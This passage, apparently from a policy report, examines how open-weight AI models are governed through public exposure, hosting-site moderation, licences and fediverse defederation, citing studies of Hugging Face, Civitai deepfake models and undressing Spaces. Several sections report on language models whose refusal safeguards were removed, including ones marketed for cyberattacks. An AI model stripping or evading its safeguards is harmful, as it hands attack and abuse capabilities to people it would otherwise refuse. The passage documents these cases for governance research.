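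Exposure changed van Strien's conduct at least as quickly as it changed Cursor's. But 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* reported that by the following week other people had uploaded datasets of 2 million, 8 million and 298 million posts, along with at least six more. The big ones were new collections rather than copies of van Strien's file, since anyone could gather posts from the same feed. The exposure therefore failed as an informal sanction if success requires reducing the harm.

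The public criticism may even have made matters worse. 404 Media attributes the larger datasets partly to trolling. The person who uploaded the 298 million posts, under a crude pseudonym, mocked objectors in the description and told them "then don't post". Someone might have published a large collection anyway, since the feed was open to everybody, but that description is hard to explain without the earlier row. Critics told the uploader of the 2 million posts that the dataset broke Bluesky's developer guidelines or European data law, but it stayed up, with a description inviting people "to have fun".

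Van Strien used his real name, worked for an employer in the same field and had colleagues who cared about consent. The pseudonymous uploader didn't put a reputation, job or working relationships at risk. People also disagreed about whether any norm had been breached, since many internet users think anyone may collect public posts. Exposure can also fail when a developer doesn't depend on the approval of the people who object. The maker of GPT-4chan, a 2022 model trained on posts from an abusive forum, dismissed researchers' condemnation until the model's host stopped the downloads.

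### Which breaches people care about

Enthusiasts who run open-weight models at home are often the people best placed to check claims about those models. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for these enthusiasts. They used software to sort 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 by topic, then read more than 120 heavily discussed threads.

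Forum members disagreed about what a developer must release before calling a model open source. Some demanded the training data and code as well as the weights, while others thought the code for running the model was enough. Members whom Lee and colleagues call pragmatists welcomed any weights they could use, and pointed out that the commercial limits in restrictive licences would never affect most people. Accusing a company of misusing the term "open source" would therefore start an argument, and some members would side with the company because it had given them something free.

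The members in the sample tended to oppose enforcement against misuse. They saw little danger in letting people modify models freely, reasoned that bad actors would exist anyway, and valued "uncensored" versions that refuse fewer requests. Exposing a developer in their community for removing a model's safeguards could easily bring the model more users.

Forum members were much stricter about exaggeration. They called out developers who seemed to have picked only flattering benchmarks, and reported when a praised model failed their own tests. Developers usually responded by running new evaluations or releasing better versions. Lee and colleagues were studying openness rather than sanctions, and did not measure how many members held each view. Still, the same forum pressed developers hard about test scores but very little about safeguards, so a skilled and attentive audience is not enough to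 enforce a norm it doesn't share.

Cursor and the Llama3-V students both faced evidence that others could check, had reputations to protect, and answered to people who agreed that developers should not pass off someone else's model as their own. The evidence against the later Bluesky uploaders was equally plain, but they had less to lose and many people saw nothing wrong. These cases are too few to show how often exposure works. They also became news because people paid attention, and accusations that everyone ignored are much harder to find.

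### Mistaken accusations and pile-ons

No one rules on a public accusation, so a wrong one can do as much damage as a right one. Du publicly complained about the licence only hours before his own company announced that Cursor's use was authorised. He was right about the model's origin but apparently did not know about the partnership.

Weak clues are especially dangerous when people go looking for offenders. Suppose 5 in every 100 models are secret copies, and all of the copies share a certain similarity, but so do 10% of the other models. Anyone who accuses every developer whose model has the similarity will accuse 5 copiers and 9 or 10 innocent developers. Shared mistakes on unpublished data are much better evidence, because a model that wasn't copied would hardly ever make the same ones.

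Even an accurate accusation can lead to excessive punishment, because an angry reply takes seconds to write and nobody decides when the target has had enough. That rules out the graduated penalties that Ostrom found in lasting communities. Van Strien did what his critics wanted within about a day, and his apology went viral along with the original post. In the Llama3-V case, Yicai's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that Sharma and Garg said the third author had written the code and had not responded when they asked for proof that it was original. Outsiders therefore could not tell how to divide the blame. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reports that Chinese state media then used the students' conduct to disparage American research in general. ModelBest's chief scientist was gentler, and said it would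 be "a great virtue" if the students admitted their mistakes and made amends.

Customs from journalism and security research would help. Journalists normally ask the people they accuse for comment. Security researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Someone who suspects a hidden base model could ask both companies and wait a day or two, which might have revealed the Cursor partnership before anyone alleged a licence breach. A warning also gives the developer time to destroy the evidence, so the accuser should first save it and have a second person reproduce the finding. Waiting makes less sense when the harm is growing hourly, as it was with Grok.

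Accusers can also separate what they saw from what they concluded. Fynn's identifier was genuine, but "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" left out the continued pretraining that Cursor had mentioned at launch and later documented. If part of an accusation is wrong, adding a correction to the original post helps more than deleting it, because screenshots of a deleted post will keep circulating without any explanation. None of this restrains the thousands of people who repeat an accusation. Forum moderators could hold accusations back until someone has reproduced the evidence, though the accuser can still post on another site.

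## What can a model-hosting site enforce once weights are public?

A model-hosting site can stop downloads without the uploader's agreement because it controls the page from which everyone else gets the files. The maker of GPT-4chan could dismiss his critics, but he had no say when the host stopped downloads of his model. A host cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

Some hosts also run models for visitors, who type a request into a web page and get back text or a picture. The visitor never receives the weights, so the host can inspect every request, refuse some, or switch the model off for everyone. A host therefore has much more control over models people run on its site than over models they download from it.

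### The host's tools

Hugging Face, the largest general-purpose host, stores more than 3 million models, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Its staff cannot examine them all, so they depend on written content rules and on users who report breaches. Reports about models are harder to judge than reports about pictures, because a moderator may have to run a model to learn what it does. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied Hugging Face, Civitai and the code-sharing site GitHub, and suggested that hosts give complainants a template listing the evidence that would justify action.

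A host has several options short of removing a model. It can delist the model, which keeps it out of search results and lists of popular models. It can switch off the demo that lets visitors try the model in a browser. It can also gate access to the files by requiring people to log in, accept terms, leave contact details or wait for approval. Hugging Face lets uploaders demand contact details, but Gorwa and Veale noted that hosts did not verify them, and warned that such a gate might amount to "friction theatre".

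| Tool | Effect on the site | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Content rules | Some uploaders stay away or change what they post | None, unless someone wants to upload a copy again |
| User reports | Moderators learn of a possible breach | None |
| Access gate | Casual visitors give up, and others may leave a name | Copies still work, but the publisher may know who has them |
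| Delisting | Only people who know where to look find the model | None |
| Switching off the demo | Visitors need a computer of their own, or a rented one | None |
| Removal | Nobody can download the model from this host | Copies still work, and their owners can post them elsewhere |
| Account ban | The uploader loses a page and followers, at least until they open another account | The uploader and everyone else keep their files |

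Restricting access to a model fails as soon as one approved user shares the files. Meta at first limited its LLaMA language model to researchers, but someone soon put it on BitTorrent, which lets users' computers send files directly to one another.

### How GPT-4chan led to fuller rules

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned an open-weight language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used the model to run a bot that posted on the board over 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a browser. When one student entered harmless tweets, it produced a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

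Hugging Face had no rule that fitted the case. Its terms of May 2021 said only that it could remove content at its discretion if it had a concern. Three days after the upload, the chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's discussion page that he did not support the experiment. But he was willing to keep the model available if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the demo and the one-click deployment. Staff eventually blocked access completely because, an employee explained, they could not find a licence or gate that would restrict the model to research. Some users objected, one arguing that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study how to detect toxic speech.

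Hugging Face then wrote fuller rules in two steps. In August 2022 it published a policy that set standards for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited public feedback. In June 2023 the company replaced this policy with a single list of restricted content, which includes sexual content made without the consent of the people shown and code designed to break into computers. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Gorwa and Veale link the first step to GPT-4chan, but by 2023 the company was hosting much more powerful models from leading laboratories and would probably have needed better rules anyway.

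A host can judge a model by its maker's intention, by known misuse, or by likely use. Hugging Face mixed all three in its list, banning some things "designed" for harm and others "used" for it. Intention is the easiest to check, since a moderator can read the title and description, but it is also the easiest to hide. To judge likely use, someone has to test the model and think about who wants it. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, Hugging Face now passes part of that work to uploaders, who must reduce the risk of misuse before posting anything that could generate child abuse or pro-terror material.

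### Deepfake models on Civitai

Civitai specialises in image models. For its first few years, it banned suggestive pictures of real people from the site but allowed models that could produce them. Someone uploading a model of an actress could comply by showing her fully clothed on the model's page, and people who downloaded it could still make whatever pictures they liked on their own computers.

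In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average. Four-fifths were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a large image model to a particular subject. Some uploaders needed only 20 photographs of a person to make one, and according to an online tutorial, training took 15 minutes. The tag was misleading, since at least one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

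The researchers then hand-labelled a separate set of models from Civitai and Hugging Face, based on two popular families of image model. They identified about 2,080 deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women.

The download count does not show how many people made sexual deepfakes. One person may have downloaded dozens of models, and for ethical reasons Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and very few "nude", but Civitai's rules gave them a reason to avoid explicit tags. The download count is still discouraging for enforcement, because each download may have left a copy that Civitai cannot delete.

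Account bans look more promising at first. One user had uploaded 975 of the models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 had posted only one, and the rest were responsible for about 96% of the total. Hawkins and colleagues recommend banning repeat uploaders, which would have halted most of the supply, at least until those users came back under new names. They also suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before publishing a model of a real person, which would be harder to evade by changing accounts.

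Civitai was stricter about models that sexualise children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no model on the site designed to produce realistic images of minors. Such models may still be common, since the people who make them have strong reasons to share them privately. But a host can apparently keep a category of model off its public pages when its rule covers the model itself and staff check for violations before publication.

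A broad rule is not enough without the effort to enforce it. Hugging Face prohibited publishing content without the explicit consent of the people represented, yet the researchers' hand-labelled set included almost 200 deepfake models from its site, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. The set contained over nine times as many from Civitai, which attracts more people who make images.

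### Undressing tools in the browser

Hugging Face also offers Spaces, small web applications that let anyone use a model in a browser without installing it. There were 1.5 million in July 2026. Norms should be easiest for a host to enforce here, because Hugging Face supplies the computers, its policy forbids non-consensual sexual content, and a user who gets a refusal has no copy of the model to use instead. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited Spaces in three ways for the nonprofit AI Forensics.

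On 25 June, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task, up to 100 per category, and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output before the user saw it, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded picture. A developer's code would not reveal safeguards inside the underlying model, so the researchers also tested the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. Seven complied when given an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain instruction to undress them, with no attempt to get around a filter.

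Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual, and recorded what people asked for. Users always got an error message instead of an image. In a week, the researchers logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. They classed 73% as sexual, and 83% of those (about 650 requests, or six in ten of the total) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Of the people targeted, 95% were women. Most seriously, 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, concerned a minor.

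The researchers used an AI model to classify the requests and checked a subset by hand, but they gave no error rate, which matters most for judgments about age. They could not tell how many of the people shown were real and how many were AI-generated, so the 650 requests are not a count of attempted NCII. The requests are not a count of users either, because someone who kept getting an error may have reworded the same request several times, and the researchers logged no accounts or addresses, to protect privacy. The audit also left out private and gated Spaces.

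Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise undressing would attract more sexual requests. That is fair for those Spaces, but other image editors may attract fewer, and a new tool that looks unrestricted could draw people other services had refused. More importantly, hundreds of these requests reached the researchers' Spaces in one week, so Hugging Face evidently did not filter them out.

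Hugging Face could probably do more. On 5 August AI Forensics reported that it had built a prototype to test whether applications can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and that the prototype had automatically found Spaces that could. If an outside nonprofit can do this, a host with access to every Space should be able to do it too, though it would still need people to review mistakes. Hugging Face received the audit's findings before publication.

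### Models with their safeguards removed

People who share undressing tools at least know that most outsiders condemn them. There is much less agreement about language models that have had their safeguards removed, meaning the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the site held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating this change. They made up only about 0.2% of the site's models, but anyone could find them by searching for the tags, so detection was not the obstacle to enforcement.

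Hugging Face's policy forbids content designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed a model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. By November the same uploader still had other models on the site with their safeguards removed, and other people were advertising models there for offensive use. The makers of one of these claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

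If marketing was the reason for the October takedown, the next uploader can post an equally capable model with a plainer description. A host could instead ban every model without safeguards, however it is described, but it would have to decide that removing safeguards is itself a breach, and many users of open-weight models would disagree. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Even a researcher who helped discover the underlying technique felt "a bit torn".

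A hosting site could reasonably leave some of these models up. Companies hire security testers to attack their own networks, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use for that. Researchers may also want to compare a model's behaviour with and without its safeguards. Security specialists have long shared dangerous tools for similar reasons. GitHub hosts a toolkit of working attacks that testers use to find weak systems. Criminals used one of those attacks in the worldwide WannaCry ransomware outbreak.

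GitHub has tried to distinguish sharing attack code from using it in attacks. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack hacking groups were already using against Microsoft's Exchange email software. Security researchers protested because they normally publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub first proposed banning tools that supported ongoing attacks, but after consulting its users it adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. In those cases, it can interrupt automated downloads while still letting people download the code by hand.

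Small obstacles to downloading are less useful for models. An attack that fetches a file from GitHub for every victim needs thousands of downloads, so a small obstacle can stop it, but someone who wants a model without safeguards needs to download it only once. Checking where testers work before granting access would preserve more of the defensive benefit while keeping out casual users, but hosts would have to verify identities, which they have mostly avoided.

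Stokel-Walker also cites evidence that the risk is real. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, one open-weight model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. The security expert Alan Woodward acknowledged that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but pointed out that mass distribution means others don't have to. A host's decision therefore matters mainly for people who lack the skill or patience to remove the safeguards.

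### Uneven decisions

In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that made China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden, then the US president, stayed up. A Hugging Face co-founder justified one removal by citing the ban on political uses in the underlying software's terms and the site's own rule against impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply to the Biden models too.

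Hugging Face published a redacted version of one takedown request. After journalists took an interest, it revealed more and said a rightsholder had made the request. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there was official pressure behind it. In 2021 GitHub had received a similar request from a Beijing industry body and apparently declined to remove the material worldwide. The two hosts reached different decisions about much the same satire, and their users could not have predicted either decision from the written rules.

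In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face staff defended judging cases individually, describing how they weigh the tensions in each context and keep the discussion open to the community. That approach suited GPT-4chan, which was already widely debated. It is harder to apply to 3 million models, and it fits poorly with the stable, general rules that Hadfield and Weingast thought collective punishment needs. An uploader who sees identical models treated differently will reasonably conclude that p is low, or that removals depend on who complains.

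### Copies on other sites

In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, an app for undressing women in photographs, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people rebuilt it and posted versions on GitHub. GitHub quickly removed several, but Gorwa and Veale still found copies there four years later. GitHub had a rule against the software and the power to remove it, but enforcing the rule required someone to keep searching for copies.

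A stricter rule can set off a rush of downloads. When Civitai began removing models in 2023, one user said they spent an hour saving every celebrity model they had liked. The company later launched Vault, private storage that lets subscribers keep their favourite models after they are deleted from the site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that when Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users organised to re-upload them to Hugging Face. Since 2023, a marketplace called Shoggoth has used peer-to-peer technology expressly to prevent moderation.

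Removing a model can still make it harder to find and use, because a mirror may lack the original's example pictures, comments and browser demo. Someone who knows exactly which file they want will probably still get it, but a curious schoolboy may give up. Neither the Civitai study nor the audit of Spaces measured how many people stop looking when a model disappears, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

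### Who controls the rules?

Hosts choose their own rules, and some don't share the norm a complainant wants enforced. When an artist objected to a model that imitated his style, Civitai's staff emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation and offered one of his own prints as the prize.

A change of owner can also affect whether users trust a site to make these decisions. Some of the anger over GitHub's removal of the Exchange code arose because Microsoft had bought GitHub in 2018 and the code attacked a Microsoft product. Hugging Face may soon face the same suspicion, because the chip company Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy the site for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says it is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so it would set the rules for rivals' models as well as its own. It also sells the chips that many people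 use to run these models, so a strict policy on downloads might cost it some business.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised to keep the site open to every model builder and to other companies' hardware. His announcement mentions safety only in a list of things Nvidia could help improve, and it makes no commitment on content rules. Delangue told CNBC that Hugging Face would remain an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia, DW reported. A host can treat competing companies fairly and still remove very little, so this neutrality does not settle whether an undressing tool should stay up.

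The US Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The inquiry is about competition, so even if officials blocked the deal or attached conditions to it, Hugging Face's management would probably still decide which models to remove.

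## Do licences and use policies bind people who download a model?

Developers use licences and acceptable-use policies, which are supposed to apply wherever a model ends up, to try to control the copies that hosts cannot delete. In 2024, when a US government agency asked about the risks of open-weight models, Meta replied that its policy for the Llama 2 language model "prohibits specific high risk use cases". Such a prohibition may not bind the people who download the model.

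### Licences and policies

A permissive licence, such as the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose, provided they pass on the licence text and copyright notices. Many AI developers now apply these software licences to model weights.

Other licences restrict what people may do with a model. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), the best-known family, forbid uses such as harassing people or giving medical advice. Meta's Llama licence does much the same by incorporating Meta's acceptable-use policy, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence and in principle loses permission to use the model.

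A developer can also publish an acceptable-use policy separately from the licence. Alibaba does this with its Qwen models, most of which carry the Apache licence, while the policy is on Alibaba's website. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a policy may bind nobody. The Apache licence grants broad rights without requiring users to accept anything, and its complete list of conditions for redistribution does not include obeying a separate policy. The policy would therefore have to work as a contract of its own, which requires the user's agreement. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face sees the Apache licence and no mention of the policy, so Alibaba would struggle to show that they had agreed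 to it.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, the page where a developer describes a model, and 85.0% had an explicit licence. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. The researchers left out Qwen's policy because the model cards do not refer to it. Including it would raise the figure to about 40%, but few downloaders will see that policy. Restrictions are also uncommon among less popular models. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face had licences that restrict use.

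### Does anyone own the weights?

A copyright licence is enforceable because someone owns the copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is usually infringement, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. The owner can sue a person who ignores those conditions, even if the two have never dealt with each other. If nobody holds copyright in a model's weights, people need no permission to copy them, and nobody can sue them for copyright infringement.

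Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that American copyright law probably does not protect a model's weights. Copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the training data and the method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training too. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

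Courts do protect the machine-readable version of a computer program, although software produces that automatically too. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from model weights because it is a translation of code a person wrote, while weights have no human-written original. A developer could instead claim that its weights contain copies of training material it owns. That claim would be awkward for AI companies, which have been telling courts that their models rarely or never store other people's work.

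This is an argument about how courts should rule, and Chae and colleagues note that no settled precedent exists yet. The answer may also differ in Europe. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that a separate EU right that protects investment in assembling a database could arguably cover weights even if copyright does not.

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract. Meta makes people click to accept its terms before they download Llama from its official pages, and an American court would probably treat that click as agreement. But a contract binds only those who made it. If the first user uploads the weights elsewhere without the terms, the next user hasn't agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley say this happens regularly, and they found a third-party page where people could use the image model Stable Diffusion without seeing any terms.

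Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that recreate rights copyright law withholds. Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for copyright infringement and sued for breach of its terms of service instead. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because only federal copyright law can grant a right to control copying. A developer that forbids people to train rival models on its outputs would be in a similar position. Terms against misuse have a better chance of being enforced. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, protects privacy rather than controlling copying. Courts in other parts of the United States are much more willing to enforce contracts that restrict copying, so the outcome could depend on where the developer sues.

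Developers have done little to test whether their licences bind people who download a model. After people began sharing the original LLaMA weights without permission, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted them, but stopped as copies spread and recipients contested the requests. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms by late 2024, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make NCII in breach of its licence. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of undressing websites, but relied on California business law rather than a model's licence. In the deterrence condition, the probability that a developer will sue has been close to zero.

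These developers probably avoid suing because it would be risky. Cost does not explain it, since some of them are among the largest companies in the world. The defendant would argue that the developer owns nothing, and a court might agree. A company that gathered its training data in breach of websites' terms would also have to explain why its own terms deserve more respect. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that access to the weights is a more pressing concern for governance than the legal restrictions attached to them.

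### Following a restriction downstream

Even an enforceable restriction does little good if the next user never learns of it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains, each linking a Hugging Face dataset to a Hugging Face model trained on it and a GitHub application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no recognisable licence. The researchers used the other 87,639 chains to measure how often each category of licence survived.

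Licences written for machine learning, such as RAILs and the Llama licence, carried over from model to application in only 4.2% of cases. Most of the time, the application had a permissive licence instead. Permissive licences carried over all the way from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with stronger obligations did so in less than 7%.

StarCoder, a widely used model that writes computer code, has a licence that restricts its use. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence of their own, 314 dropped the StarCoder licence label. Someone who builds on one of those 314 applications won't find StarCoder's restrictions in its licence.

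These figures measure only labels, so they don't show whether developers followed the restrictions, whether or not they kept the original label. The makers of all 314 applications may have respected every restriction. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on an application may also mean it to cover only their own code. Many applications fetch the model from Hugging Face when they run, and the original licence is still on the model's page there.

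The sample is also limited, because the researchers could follow only models whose developers declare their training data, which is 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, and they concentrated on popular ones. The chains also overlap. One small language model has 21 declared datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, so it alone could account for almost 35,000 chains. The percentages therefore reflect a few heavily used models more than the typical developer.

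An earlier paper by the same research group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave a figure that sounds very different. It reported that 35.5% of links between models and applications (128,568 of 362,424) conflicted with the model's licence. The study counted conflicts among all links, including those from permissively licensed models, which have few terms to break. It counted a conflict when an application replaced a machine-learning licence with a permissive one, because machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. These cases made up 84.9% of the conflicts, and without them the rate would be about 5%. When the researchers applied European Commission rules designed for ordinary software, the rate was only 3.2%, and rules from an earlier academic study gave 1.1%. The amount of law-breaking therefore depends largely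 on how one reads licences that no court has interpreted.

Restrictions also disappear when people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found a different licence in 15% of cases, mostly a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative model to include a copy of the agreement, but developers who changed the licence on Gemma derivatives most often chose Apache or MIT. Restrictions are still lost much less often at this stage than when developers build a model into an application.

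Carelessness probably explains much of it. People neglect even the simple conditions of permissive licences, so they are unlikely to study a list of forbidden uses. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8% of models labelled with a permissive licence lacked the full licence text that users are supposed to pass on. Among applications using models that did include the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. The 95.1% survival rate for permissive licences therefore shows that people copied a licence label or happened to choose a similar one, not that they complied with its terms.

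### Policies without lawsuits

Chae and colleagues reply that a policy can be useful even when nobody can sue over it. People can learn from it what the developer expects, users can report breaches, and hosts can delist or remove models that people repeatedly misuse. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, people need a "common logic" before they will punish anyone together, and a written policy could supply some of it. The dispute over Cursor's use of Kimi worked partly in this way, because critics could point to a specific attribution clause.

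Developers are already starting to use common wording for the restrictions they place on models. McDuff and colleagues ran a public tool that lets developers build a licence from 25 standard restrictions, and people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. The team also found similar wording in the restrictions of several major developers. For example, the licences or policies for Llama, Gemma and the language model BLOOM all ban harassment. Hosts could apply one familiar list more easily than hundreds of different ones.

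But a policy can only help people act on breaches they can see and already object to. It will not persuade enthusiasts who want models without safeguards that removing them is wrong. There is also no good evidence yet that policies reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues suggest that future work compare misuse rates between models with and without use policies. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) likewise treats RAILs as expressing ethical commitments but still needing broader oversight.

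Policies of doubtful legal force can also do harm, mainly to people who take them seriously. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, once warned users in its terms that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You". Researchers who were testing whether image models reproduced copyrighted work complained that the wording discouraged such research, and Midjourney later dropped it. An ambiguous clause may also keep a company with a legal department from using a model, though an anonymous maker of deepfakes will probably not read it.

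### Tools for tracking adherence

McDuff and colleagues want better tools for checking whether users follow a licence. The most developed tools compare licence labels. In 2025, Jewitt and colleagues built LicenseRec, a prototype that looks for conflicts between a model's licence and an application's, then recommends a licence that would satisfy both. It found at least one suitable licence for 86.4% of these conflicts. The tool could help a programmer who made an honest mistake, but it depends on the labels being right. It also cannot make a commercial product compliant if the licence of the underlying model forbids commercial use.

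Other tools examine code or models. Code scanners can show that an application uses a model, but often not what people do with it, since the same program could summarise medical papers for a student or advise a patient. Developers can give a model a fingerprint, a hidden pattern of behaviour that identifies it and may persist in derivative models. Fingerprints are well suited to enforcing the attribution norm because they could expose a developer who conceals a base model, much as shared mistakes exposed Llama3-V. Watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's output, might link a deepfake to the model that made it, but would not by themselves identify the person responsible.

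Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to back up their licences with contracts or gated access. Gated access is easy to evade, but it at least ensures that the first downloader has seen and agreed to the terms. It works best with companies that want a lasting relationship with the developer.

None of these tools can detect a person who runs a model offline and publishes nothing. McDuff and colleagues expect that developers who cannot track misuse may instead try to make the model itself perform badly at forbidden tasks. Developers would then not need to identify or sue anyone, but people who can download a model's weights can also change them. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3% of a model's weights disabled its safeguards.

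## How do fediverse servers enforce rules on one another?

A licence is little use against someone who makes abusive images offline, but once they post the images, other people can respond. On the fediverse, those people are mostly volunteers who run servers, and each controls only the accounts on their own server. Kissane and Kazemi (2024), in *Findings Report*, compare servers to sovereign powers, which can negotiate or break off relations but cannot give each other orders. They interviewed 16 people from 11 teams that run medium-sized servers. They chose teams that take moderation seriously, so most servers are probably moderated less well.

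### From a complaint to defederation

Suppose a program runs an account on a server called Birch. It finds photographs of women, uses an AI model to make fake nudes from them and posts the results as replies. One of the women, Maya, has her account on another server, Alder. Both servers run Mastodon, the most widely used fediverse software.

Maya can block the account, but that hides it only from her. She can also report it to Alder's moderators. The moderator who opens her report sees the picture but has to click through to Birch to read the conversation around it. In the 2024 version of Mastodon that Kissane and Kazemi examined, Maya would not hear what the moderator decided.

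The moderator can limit the account, which hides it from Alder members who do not already follow it. Suspending the account deletes Alder's record of it and rejects all messages to or from it. Mastodon's warnings and account freezes work only on a server's own members. Whatever the moderator chooses, people on Birch and thousands of other servers can still see the pictures.

Only Birch's operators can delete the account at its source. Mastodon had no dedicated channel between moderation teams, so Alder's moderator may have to send Birch's operators a direct message or find them in a chat group. The teams that Kissane and Kazemi interviewed rarely got an answer when they reported a problem to another server.

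If Birch does nothing, Alder can act against the whole server. It can limit every Birch account, or refuse images from Birch while still accepting text. The last resort is defederation, which stops all posts and messages between the two servers. Mastodon also deletes the follows between their members.

| Step | Who stops seeing the account | Who can still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Maya blocks the account | Maya | Everyone else |
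| Maya reports it | Nobody | Everyone |
| Alder limits the account | Alder members who do not follow it | Its followers on Alder, and people on other servers |
| Alder suspends the account | Everyone on Alder | People on other servers |
| Birch deletes the account | Everyone | People who saved the pictures |
| Alder limits Birch | Alder members who do not follow the account; the same applies to all other Birch accounts | Its followers on Alder, and people on other servers |
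| Alder defederates from Birch | Everyone on Alder, who also lose contact with all other Birch accounts | People on Birch and on any server still connected to it |

Defederation therefore protects Alder's members from unwanted posts, but it does not take the pictures down. The account could keep posting pictures of Maya to everyone else, and she would be less likely to find out. Birch's other members, who may never have heard of the account, lose contact with their friends on Alder.

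Kissane and Kazemi report that most mainstream servers cut off those that host plainly illegal material. But a server that has been cut off stays online until the police or its hosting company acts.

The threat of defederation matters most to operators whose members want to talk to the rest of the network, and much less to a few trolls with their own server. An interviewee in *Fediverse Blocklists* (Gehl, 2025) said that such a group can buy a cheap domain name, set up a new server and be harassing people again within 20 minutes.

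Small servers can punish one another fairly easily, but very large servers are hard to punish because blocking one cuts a server's own members off from a huge number of people. In June 2024 mastodon.social had about 230,000 monthly users, while most of the fediverse's 29,000 or so servers were tiny. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), two moderators wanted to block large servers such as mastodon.social because they thought the moderation was poor. Several of Kissane and Kazemi's operators also said that most everyday reports of spam and harassment concern members of very large, lightly moderated servers.

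### What defederation changes

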